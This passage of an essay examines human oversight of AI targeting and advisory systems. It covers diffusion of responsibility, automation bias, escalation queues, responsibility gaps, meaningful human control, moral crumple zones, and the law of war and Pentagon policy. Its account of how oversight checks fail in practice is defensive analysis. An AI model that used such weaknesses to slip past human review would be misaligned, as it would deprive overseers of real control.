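Psychologists call the loss of effort in the third row "diffusion of responsibility". In Darley and Latané's classic experiment (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Unlike two officers on watch, the students had no assigned duty, so the effect on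 trained crews may be smaller. But an extra delay of 41 seconds, the increase with one other listener, would use up most of a one-minute window.

Research closer to the officer's task is not encouraging either. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews on a simulated flight were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to flag.

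A required second check can lose its independence in practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of these were checked independently. For more than nine in ten of the 3,563, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The study was observational and had too few independent checks to judge whether those work, so it is evidence only against double-checking as it is usually done.

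A second reviewer is independent to the extent that they use different data, answer before hearing the first reviewer's view, and have no reason to fear disagreeing. In face matching, two officers who separately compare the same blurred photograph meet only the second condition. The second review would add more if one officer compared the faces and the other checked whether the person could have been in that place at that time.

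Requiring two approvals also makes it harder to act on a correct recommendation. If each officer wrongly rejects 10 percent of real threats, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve blocks the response to 19 percent. The second check can still be worthwhile when the decision is whether to attack a building and waiting does little harm, but it may not be when a missile is incoming. Some two-person rules have another purpose. The two officers in an American missile launch centre must act together so that neither can launch alone, but both receive the same order, and their role is not to check the evidence behind the warning.

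Escalation adds a second person only when the officer asks for one or a case meets a set condition. This saves effort, but the expert on call can become a bottleneck. Suppose twenty officers each make three calls in an eight-hour shift, and each call takes the expert five minutes. The expert is then busy 62.5 percent of the time, and the average caller waits more than eight minutes, by the queueing formula used earlier. With a five-minute review window, most of the help would come too late. To keep the average wait under thirty seconds, one expert could take only about nine calls a shift. An escalation rule therefore needs a named person, a limit on how many officers share that person, and an instruction for what to do if nobody answers.

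Which answer triggers the call also matters. The Allegheny County hotline required a supervisor's approval only to reject a mandatory investigation. This rule protects against careless dismissal, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than disagreeing. Where a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, both answers should take about the same effort.

### Training, workload and the freedom to refuse

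Training people about automation bias helps with only part of the problem. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, it reduced how often participants followed wrong automated instructions but not how often they missed things the automation failed to flag. This is plausible because a trained person can question an instruction on the screen more easily than notice a missing one. The organisation needs better displays and separate monitoring to address the second kind of error. Training the officer who gives final approval would not have added the word "school" to the Minab entry, so the analysts and commanders who manage the data need training just as much. The Intercept reports that the civilian protection centre had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies before the cuts.

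A limit on workload is easier to write down and enforce. American federal rules allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 slides of cells, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours, and the work must take at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide. The five-second proposal for weapons lacks this combination of a maximum volume and a minimum time. An organisation could set a similar limit for an officer by measuring how long a proper review takes and allowing for bursts. It also has to decide what happens to cases above the limit. In a hospital, a second doctor could take them. For targets that can wait, the software should stop sending more.

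Limits and checks do little if an officer expects punishment for using them. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's centre, told ProPublica that the department placed him on leave after he criticised the cuts in newspapers. Cohen reports that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. An analyst who doubts a target could conclude from both cases that speaking up is risky, although neither man was refusing a machine's recommendation under a deadline and the second case concerns an agency's findings after a strike. In his letter, Kaine asks what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows.

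Aviation offers a partial model for this kind of protection. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system has collected a very large number of reports, which shows that people will use such protection but not how many accidents it has prevented. The model is only partial because reporting a mistake afterwards is easier than refusing an order when it is given.

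Protecting an officer under a deadline would have to begin with written authority to reject or delay a recommendation, and a quick way to record the reason. Reviewers should judge the decision by what the officer could know at the time, and examine approvals as closely as refusals, because officers will learn to approve if only refusals lead to an interview. The protection cannot be unconditional, because an officer who rejects everything is also dangerous, and a delay in air defence or an emergency department can lead to deaths. A commander can reassign such an officer based on many decisions, including how often the refusals were right, without punishing a single reasonable decision that turned out badly.

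## Moral responsibility when the officer cannot verify the advice

Suppose the naval officer with sixty seconds to decide about the fast boat follows every step of her protocol, but this time the fishing crew has switched off its identification signal. The receiver picks up nothing, so her sources do not conflict. She approves the attack, and it kills four fishermen. The recommendation was wrong, but she could not have found that out within the minute. Her navy may owe the families compensation, and a court may have to decide whether anyone broke the law, but whether she deserves moral blame is a separate question.

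### Contributing to the harm and being able to know

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if that person contributed to it and could have known enough about what they were doing.

The officer plainly contributed to the attack, because in approval mode the ship would not have fired unless she said yes. In veto mode, she would have contributed by failing to stop the attack. That failure counts for less if she had little time to object, and for nothing if her veto could not have reached the weapon.

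It is harder to say whether she could have known enough. She could not have known that this was a fishing boat, but she knew she had not identified it. If the navy had correctly told her that one in 100 such recommendations is wrong, she knowingly took a 1 percent risk of killing innocent people, and she deserves blame only if that risk was too high for what the attack was meant to prevent. If the navy had told her one in 100 but the real figure was one in five, the risk was 20 times what she had reason to believe. That gives her a good excuse, though whoever produced the figure may not have one.

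She would be much more to blame if the boat's signal had been on and she had not looked at the receiver, because checking would have taken seconds. The deadline excuses her only for not knowing what she had no time to find out.

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and others proposed for effective human oversight. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A disciplined and well-meaning officer with a working "reject" button meets the last three. But if nobody has told her where the system fails, she lacks an adequate understanding of it and cannot gain one before the deadline.

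### Can a harm leave nobody to blame?

If the officer has an excuse, there may be nobody else to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Traditionally, a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought this arrangement does not work for learning machines, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour.

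Matthias considered having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the program. He also thought operators can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. The officer is present and has authority, but she can't do the checking that would justify giving her the responsibility.

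His argument is weakest in a footnote where he dismisses statistics. He considered them no help in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost optimally does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But people are often responsible for risks whose outcomes they cannot predict. A doctor who prescribes a drug that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 does not know which patient it will be, but must still be able to defend the prescription. Likewise, if a targeting system is wrong 1 percent of the time and a commander uses it for 1,000 strikes, about ten wrong strikes are foreseeable, even though nobody can say beforehand which ones they will be. Someone either decided that this number was acceptable or did not ask what it would be.

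The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they could not foresee. The commander did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility. He held that respect for an enemy requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

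Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected the speed of combat to make this impractical. He also saw that "a version of the problem" remains when a human makes the final decision. His example was a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asked whether we can still blame the pilot for relying on an icon that is wrong. He left the question open, but warned that holding an officer responsible for what they could not control risks punishing them unfairly.

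Several critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command to settle who is responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than on AI. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) objects to treating military AI as a single automated weapon, because many armed forces use it in teams of people and machines. It warns that the wrong framework could make a gap inevitable and misplace responsibility.

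The critics have the better case for the systems in use today. Even *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013), which takes Sparrow's problem seriously, notes that it arises only for machines that choose their own goals yet cannot feel pain or pleasure. Software that labels boats does not choose its own goals. But the critics have not shown that somebody is to blame for every death. If the developer tested well, the commander set sensible limits and the officer used her minute properly, the fishermen's deaths may be an accident for which nobody is to blame. Matthias described such a case, in which a technician steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole. Such accidents are familiar, and tolerable if they are rare. It is more worrying if an organisation divides the work so that each person can truthfully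 say that checking was somebody else's job.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from control instead of blame. Their theory of meaningful human control sets two conditions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains and builds on.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons changed. A system can meet this condition for immediate reasons and fail it for broader ones. Giulio Mecacci's example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A naval system might likewise respond correctly to a boat's speed and heading but recommend just as many attacks in a fishing ground as in an empty sea. It would then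 fail to track the navy's reason for sparing fishermen.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. That person does not have to be the officer. If the developer's engineers understand the system but have no say in where the navy uses it, and the commander has a say but does not understand it, nobody satisfies the condition. Adding an officer to approve each attack does not help if she does not understand the system either.

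The theory is useful before anyone dies, because people can apply both tests in advance, but it helps less afterwards because it doesn't settle how much blame each person deserves. Baum and colleagues also report a disagreement about whose reasons count. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must respond to good reasons, since one that acted on a commander's bad motives would not be under meaningful control. But good reasons may apply equally to everybody, in which case knowing that a system tracks them doesn't show who is responsible for it.

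### Crumple zones and moral buffers

In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest the accident. Madeleine Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame for a system's failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives her example of Air France flight 447, whose pilots took most of the blame for its crash. Elish argues that the crash came from the interaction between the pilots and the automation, and no certification covered that interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in a way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be counted as having failed. Kroll and colleagues expect that if a hospital chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take, the blame will likewise fall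 on the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

A person in a crumple zone may still be partly at fault. Kroll and colleagues also apply Elish's idea to the driver in the fatal Uber crash, who was allegedly watching a phone. The driver could be at fault for that and still carry blame that belonged to the company, whose software warned the driver too late. A person is in a crumple zone if their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would have been in one if they had taken all the blame, because the Army had trained them to trust a computer with a known fault.

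Cummings worries about the opposite problem, an officer who feels too little responsibility. She uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance a computer can put between people and their actions. Part of that distance is physical, since officers may never see the people they kill. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 70 percent refused when the other person was close by, but only 35 percent refused when that person was in another room and out of contact.

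The rest of the buffer comes from treating the computer as the decision-maker. Hospitals use a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but Cummings fears that an overworked doctor could come to think that the computer had made the decision to end life support. She also criticises a missile-planning program that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog made planning an attack feel like a game.

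Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility, and the evidence for it is indirect. Milgram's participants obeyed a person, not a computer, and nobody has shown that a cartoon dog changes how officers plan strikes. She also describes a better source of evidence, an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their decisions on a simulated flight made fewer errors of automation bias and performed better overall. Feeling accountable can therefore make people more careful if they have something to check. It cannot help an officer detect an error that none of her instruments show, and it may push her to reject good recommendations if she is blamed only for wrong approvals.

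The same officer can feel less responsible for a decision because a machine advised it (a "moral buffer") and later take the blame for an outcome she had little control over (a "moral crumple zone"). She may approve an attack believing that the machine made the decision, and an inquiry may later find that she made it.

### One choice or six

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when a machine narrows their choices. They analysed answers from 274 participants recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When each video stopped, six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action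 or reject them all. The AI left the correct action available in every video except the last, where every action led to a crash. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they felt.

People with a single action decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, but felt less responsible. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility. The higher accuracy with one action is weak evidence about people's judgement, because the only button they could press was the right one. They could reject it, but did so in only about 3 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone.

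It is less clear whether people attributed the responsibility they no longer felt to anyone else. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change. According to the paper's abstract, neither did their ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

These ratings measure felt responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility. In the last video, nobody in any group could have prevented the crash, yet people who had chosen among several useless actions felt more responsible than those who had only one. An organisation could exploit this by giving an officer a second, obviously bad option so that she feels the decision is hers. Faas and colleagues warn against such designs and argue that these designs should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

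The officer in approval mode most resembles the group with one action, but her refusal can matter more than theirs. Rejecting an attack on a harmless boat saves the fishermen, while rejecting an interception of a real missile is closer to the experiment, where refusing only let the drone crash. The participants were also lay people watching videos with nothing real at stake, and a trained officer who has just killed someone might feel responsible however few actions were available to her. All participants had the same seven seconds, so the study does not show how a deadline affects felt responsibility.

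### Does accepting the post mean accepting the risk?

The best argument for holding the officer responsible anyway is that she agreed to be. She took the post, with its rank and pay, knowing that the machine makes mistakes and that somebody has to decide. People often accept responsibility for things they do not control. For example, someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend cannot, even with no say in how the friend spent the money.

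Champagne and Tonkens develop this idea for autonomous weapons, calling it "blank check" responsibility. A person of high military or political standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapons do, in return for a prestigious office. Picking someone to blame afterward would be scapegoating, but in their view informed consent makes the arrangement fair. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a similar "moral gambit". According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), their proposal would have designers, developers and users knowingly accept responsibility for outcomes that nobody could predict, but only for non-lethal weapons.

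The reply is that nobody can accept a duty they cannot perform. If verifying a recommendation takes an hour, an officer who promises to verify each one within a minute has promised the impossible. She does no wrong by failing to keep that promise, but she may have done wrong by making it if she knew it was impossible and let others rely on it.

Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend goes bankrupt, but is not to blame for the bankruptcy. Similarly, an officer can agree to explain her decision, cooperate with an inquiry or even give up her post after a fatal error, because these things are within her power. But she can't make herself blameworthy for an error she had no means of detecting just by agreeing to be blamed. Her post also includes duties she can perform within a minute, such as reading the date of the data, checking the second source and applying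 the rule for conflicts. Before the alert, she can report that the window is too short. If she neglects these duties, her acceptance of the post is a good reason to blame her.

Consent also has to be informed and reasonably free. In the arrangement Champagne and Tonkens describe, a powerful person accepts risk in exchange for prestige. A junior naval officer assigned to the desk, or a doctor scheduled for the night shift, gets little in exchange and may not be able to refuse. If the officer has never seen the system's error rate, she cannot have agreed to the risk. The argument from consent therefore applies better to the admiral or minister who chose to use the system than to the person who approves its recommendations.

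Chomanski doubts that senior people would ever face the consequences they had agreed to accept. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, found no violation of law and punished nobody. Chomanski argues that American military justice gives commanders little reason to pursue such cases, particularly when an investigation might cast doubt on their own judgement. Junior staff weren't punished either, so the case is not an example of a moral crumple zone, but it does suggest that a promise to accept responsibility means little unless someone outside the chain of command can enforce it.

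### Whose ignorance is culpable?

Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have been expected to know better. That depends on whether they could have found out, whether it was their job to do so, and whether the effort was reasonable given the harm at stake. Several weeks of testing is a small effort compared with the harm of wrong attacks, and a developer has time for it but the officer does not. The table applies this to the fishermen's deaths.

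| Person | What they could have found out | When their ignorance is culpable |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | What the sensors, the dates and the second source show within the minute | She skips a check she had time for |
| Commander | How long reviews really take; whether local fishing crews switch off their signals | The commander never asks, or discourages officers from reporting problems |
| Buyer | Whether anyone tested the system on fishing boats in similar waters | The buyer accepts one overall accuracy figure without asking what it covers |
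| Developer | Where the system fails, and how confident it appears when it does | The developer skips obvious tests or keeps the results from users |

The officer's receiver picked up no signal, and she reasonably took this as a sign that no fishing boat was there. If fishing crews in the area often switch off their signals, it was her commander's job to find out that a missing signal was weak evidence, so her excuse counts against the commander.

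Some people are ignorant because others keep information from them. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by pointing to its record in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The pilots' ignorance excused them, and it was also part of the reason to blame Boeing.

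Organisations can also avoid learning what they would rather not know. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates could hurt the bank. Its risk department then changed the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. If commanders bypassed the age alerts before the Minab strike, as reported, they would be in a similar position, because they could have known that the data were old even if they did not know about the school.

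A warning can transfer responsibility, as Sparrow noted about manufacturers who disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets. But the warning has to reach someone who can act on it. If the developer tells the buyer that the system confuses fishing boats with attack craft, the buyer can keep it out of fishing grounds. An officer who sees the same warning on her screen with a minute to decide can do little except reject every attack on a small boat.

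### Answering for earlier decisions

Baum and colleagues shift much of the responsibility to the time before the machine acts. They write about AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, such as handling a professor's email, where having to approve every action would defeat the purpose. In anticipatory oversight, the person in charge sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which values it must respect and when it must hand a decision back. That person then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. Declining one student's request for a meeting may be sensible, but the professor might notice only by reviewing the whole week that her agent has been turning away mostly students.

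Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. An answerable person owes others an explanation. The explanation may be a justification, which shows that the conduct was right, or an excuse, which admits a fault but shows that blame would be unfair. Blame becomes appropriate only if both fail. They also argue that answerability is strict, meaning it holds even if the person did nothing wrong.

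David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues answer with a distinction made by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors. The person may have had no chance to prevent this particular harm at the time, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type.

That reply fits the commander and the developer much better than the officer. They had months to test the system, limit where it could recommend attacks and decide what silence on the receiver should mean. The officer had one minute and used rules that other people had written. She must still explain what she did in that minute, and may have to answer for any warning signs she noticed on earlier shifts and did not report. The fishermen's families can demand that the commander justify using the system there at all, and that the developer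 explain any failure to make it follow the navy's limits. In this view, blaming the officer for a skipped check would not reduce what the commander has to answer for, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

The account has gaps where the officer most needs it. Baum and colleagues consider only one person in charge of one or more AI agents. They leave out cases where an institution is in charge or where several people share the oversight, as they do in a navy or a hospital. They also acknowledge that written instructions and inspection records can satisfy a regulator without changing what the machine does. They would forbid using a high-risk system that nobody can oversee properly. For the officer, that would mean keeping the system out of waters where a minute is not enough to recognise a fishing boat.

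## Who answers in law

If the fishermen's families went to court, the judges would have to decide whether somebody broke a particular rule. Their decision would affect whom the state can punish, who has to pay the families, and who owes them an explanation. Military and civilian law differ on all of these. The law of war permits armed forces to kill but requires them to take precautions, so a mistaken killing is not automatically unlawful. Civilian law gives doctors no such permission to do harm, but it excuses many mistakes that a competent doctor could have made.

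### The duty to check a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that they are not aiming at civilians or civilian property. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. An officer who approves a strike decides on it, and the staff who put the target on the list planned it, so both have these duties.

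When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The time available is one of those circumstances. In sixty seconds, the naval officer can read the date of an image and look at her receiver, but she cannot send a drone. Article 57 requires her to take every practicable step towards establishing that the recommendation is correct, but she does not have to succeed. But a commander can't always plead lack of time. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, waiting a day for a new photograph is usually feasible.

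The treaty also requires attackers who are unsure whether a school, a house or a place of worship is in military use to presume that it is not. An officer who looks at a school and records "cannot tell" therefore has a legal reason not to strike it.

The detailed duties in Article 57 cover attacks that could harm civilians or their property on land. For attacks at sea, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly less demanding according to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty. Much older customary rules protect coastal fishing boats as long as they take no part in the fighting.

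More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain and Australia. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and Iran are not parties, so the treaty itself did not bind any of the three when the war began in February 2026. But states that stay out of a treaty are still bound by customary international law, which is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. The legal researcher Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the duty to verify targets is part of customary law.

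The United States has disputed how the Red Cross identifies customary rules, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military targets. American courts can also apply customary international law. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the Supreme Court held that such custom was part of American law and ruled that the US Navy had unlawfully captured two Cuban fishing boats. That case concerned seized property, and families of people killed in combat have had much less success in later cases.

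### Judging the decision without hindsight

Courts judge an attacker by the situation as it appeared at the time. This is called the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. They were not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the Finnmark charge in 1948 because he could honestly have concluded, from the facts as he saw them, that the destruction was necessary.

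The rule does not protect commanders who avoid finding things out. Britain's statement on ratifying Additional Protocol I refers to information "reasonably available" to the commander, which can include a report that nobody opened. Judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise asked what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have believed.

A German case shows how these tests work when an officer depends on a source he cannot check. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank near a German base at Kunduz in Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein feared the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs. On the video from American aircraft, the people around the tankers appeared only as dots. An informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents, and Klein's staff went back to him at least seven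 times to confirm this. Klein rejected the pilots' suggestion to fly low over the tankers first and ordered them to bomb. The attack killed dozens of people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel.

German prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were there. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim, partly because it found that he had used the available reconnaissance. Yet seven calls to one informant provide little more independent evidence than one, and a low pass might have scattered the crowd. The courts treated the repeated check more leniently than its value as evidence justified. An officer who consults the same database several times might be treated similarly, though another court could be stricter.

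### Can it be reasonable to rely on the machine?

Armed forces have always relied on sources that the person giving the order cannot inspect, such as radar and informants they seldom meet. If relying on an unverifiable source made an attack unlawful, almost no long-range attack would be lawful. An AI recommendation is therefore not unacceptable merely because the officer doesn't know how the software produced it.

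Gbele argues that having a human make the decision is not enough if opaque or poorly tested software shaped the information that person saw. In her view, the duty to verify covers the whole targeting process, so commanders must assess the system's reliability as well as the target. She points out that journalists identified the Minab school from public sources, which suggests that the military could feasibly have checked it too. No international court has adopted her reading for AI, but it fits the wording of Article 57, since the people who plan attacks can feasibly test the software.

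The reliability of the whole system may also help a commander's defence. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, but that a few failures do not prove the system inadequate if it works in a very high percentage of cases. This standard is sensible for a small campaign but harder to accept for a large one. In the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, even a 1 percent error rate would have meant about 130 mistaken strikes. The law sets no minimum success rate for an adequate targeting system.

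The officer's reliance on the fast-boat recommendation is easiest to defend if the navy has tested the system in similar waters, she has made the checks she had time for, nothing contradicts the recommendation, and waiting would be dangerous. A confidence score of 94 percent adds little to that defence unless somebody has shown that recommendations with this score are right about 94 percent of the time.

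### Honest mistakes and war crimes

An unlawful attack is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. An officer who honestly mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft does not intend to attack civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An admiral who knows that the software often confuses fishing boats with warships and uses it in a fishing ground anyway might be reckless.

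The doctrine of command responsibility would not make that admiral liable for an honest mistake by the officer. It makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew about them, or had good reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the officer's mistake was honest, she committed no war crime, and the software is not a subordinate who can commit one. A prosecutor would have to show that the admiral's own conduct was criminal.

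National military law can punish lesser faults. An American court martial can convict someone of negligent dereliction of duty, for example, though commanders often prefer internal discipline. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook it for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

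### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders and even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, requires a state that violates the laws of land warfare to pay compensation if the case demands it. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule.

There must still be a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as one. The state has a weaker claim to a reasonable mistake than the officer does. She can say nobody told her about the fishing crews, but if another part of the navy knew, the navy as a whole had the information. The same argument applies to Minab, where an analyst had reportedly questioned the target years earlier.

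Families have few ways to enforce this responsibility. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims arising from combat, and it extended that protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

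The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade ended similarly. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The tribunal committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information.

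In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be required to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. This would help the families and give governments a financial reason to test their systems. But states would have to agree to it, and those with the most advanced weapons would have the most to lose.

### What American policy requires

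The Pentagon has its own rules on top of the law of war. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. This is not a general requirement to keep a human in the loop, since a commander may study an area, decide to launch a weapon, and then let it operate on its own.

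Human approval matters in the directive mainly because it affects how closely the Pentagon examines a weapon. If a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous, and it normally needs no special approval from senior officials. Most weapons that select their own targets need that approval before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised defences of ships and bases. The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to look at a target before selecting it, so a system could qualify as semi-autonomous even if its operators approved every target within two seconds.

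The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring the Pentagon to report when a waiver lasts longer than planned.

Rules written for weapons are hard to apply to software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring weapons review closer to where many mistakes begin, because the software filters what to show before an officer sees a recommendation.

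### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In a letter a week later, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. It asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations.

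The update was due by 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) still described it as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The change could be small. In 2023 a Department of Defense official called that year's update "a clarification, not a major change". But the 2026 memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the new version could reduce the amount of review.

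Congress has been considering whether to write such rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly was among those who pushed for the provision, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

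On its own, the phrase could mean that the officer has real control or only that there is someone to blame. The rest of the committee's text suggests control. It would require that operators can supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, and stop it or take over manually. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, which would help investigators after a mistaken attack. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. As Liang describes it, the text sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many recommendations one person may handle. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

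The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update its policy to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Such procedures would make it harder for everyone to deny responsibility. But if they named only the last person to press a button, they would make it easier to turn that person into a moral crumple zone.

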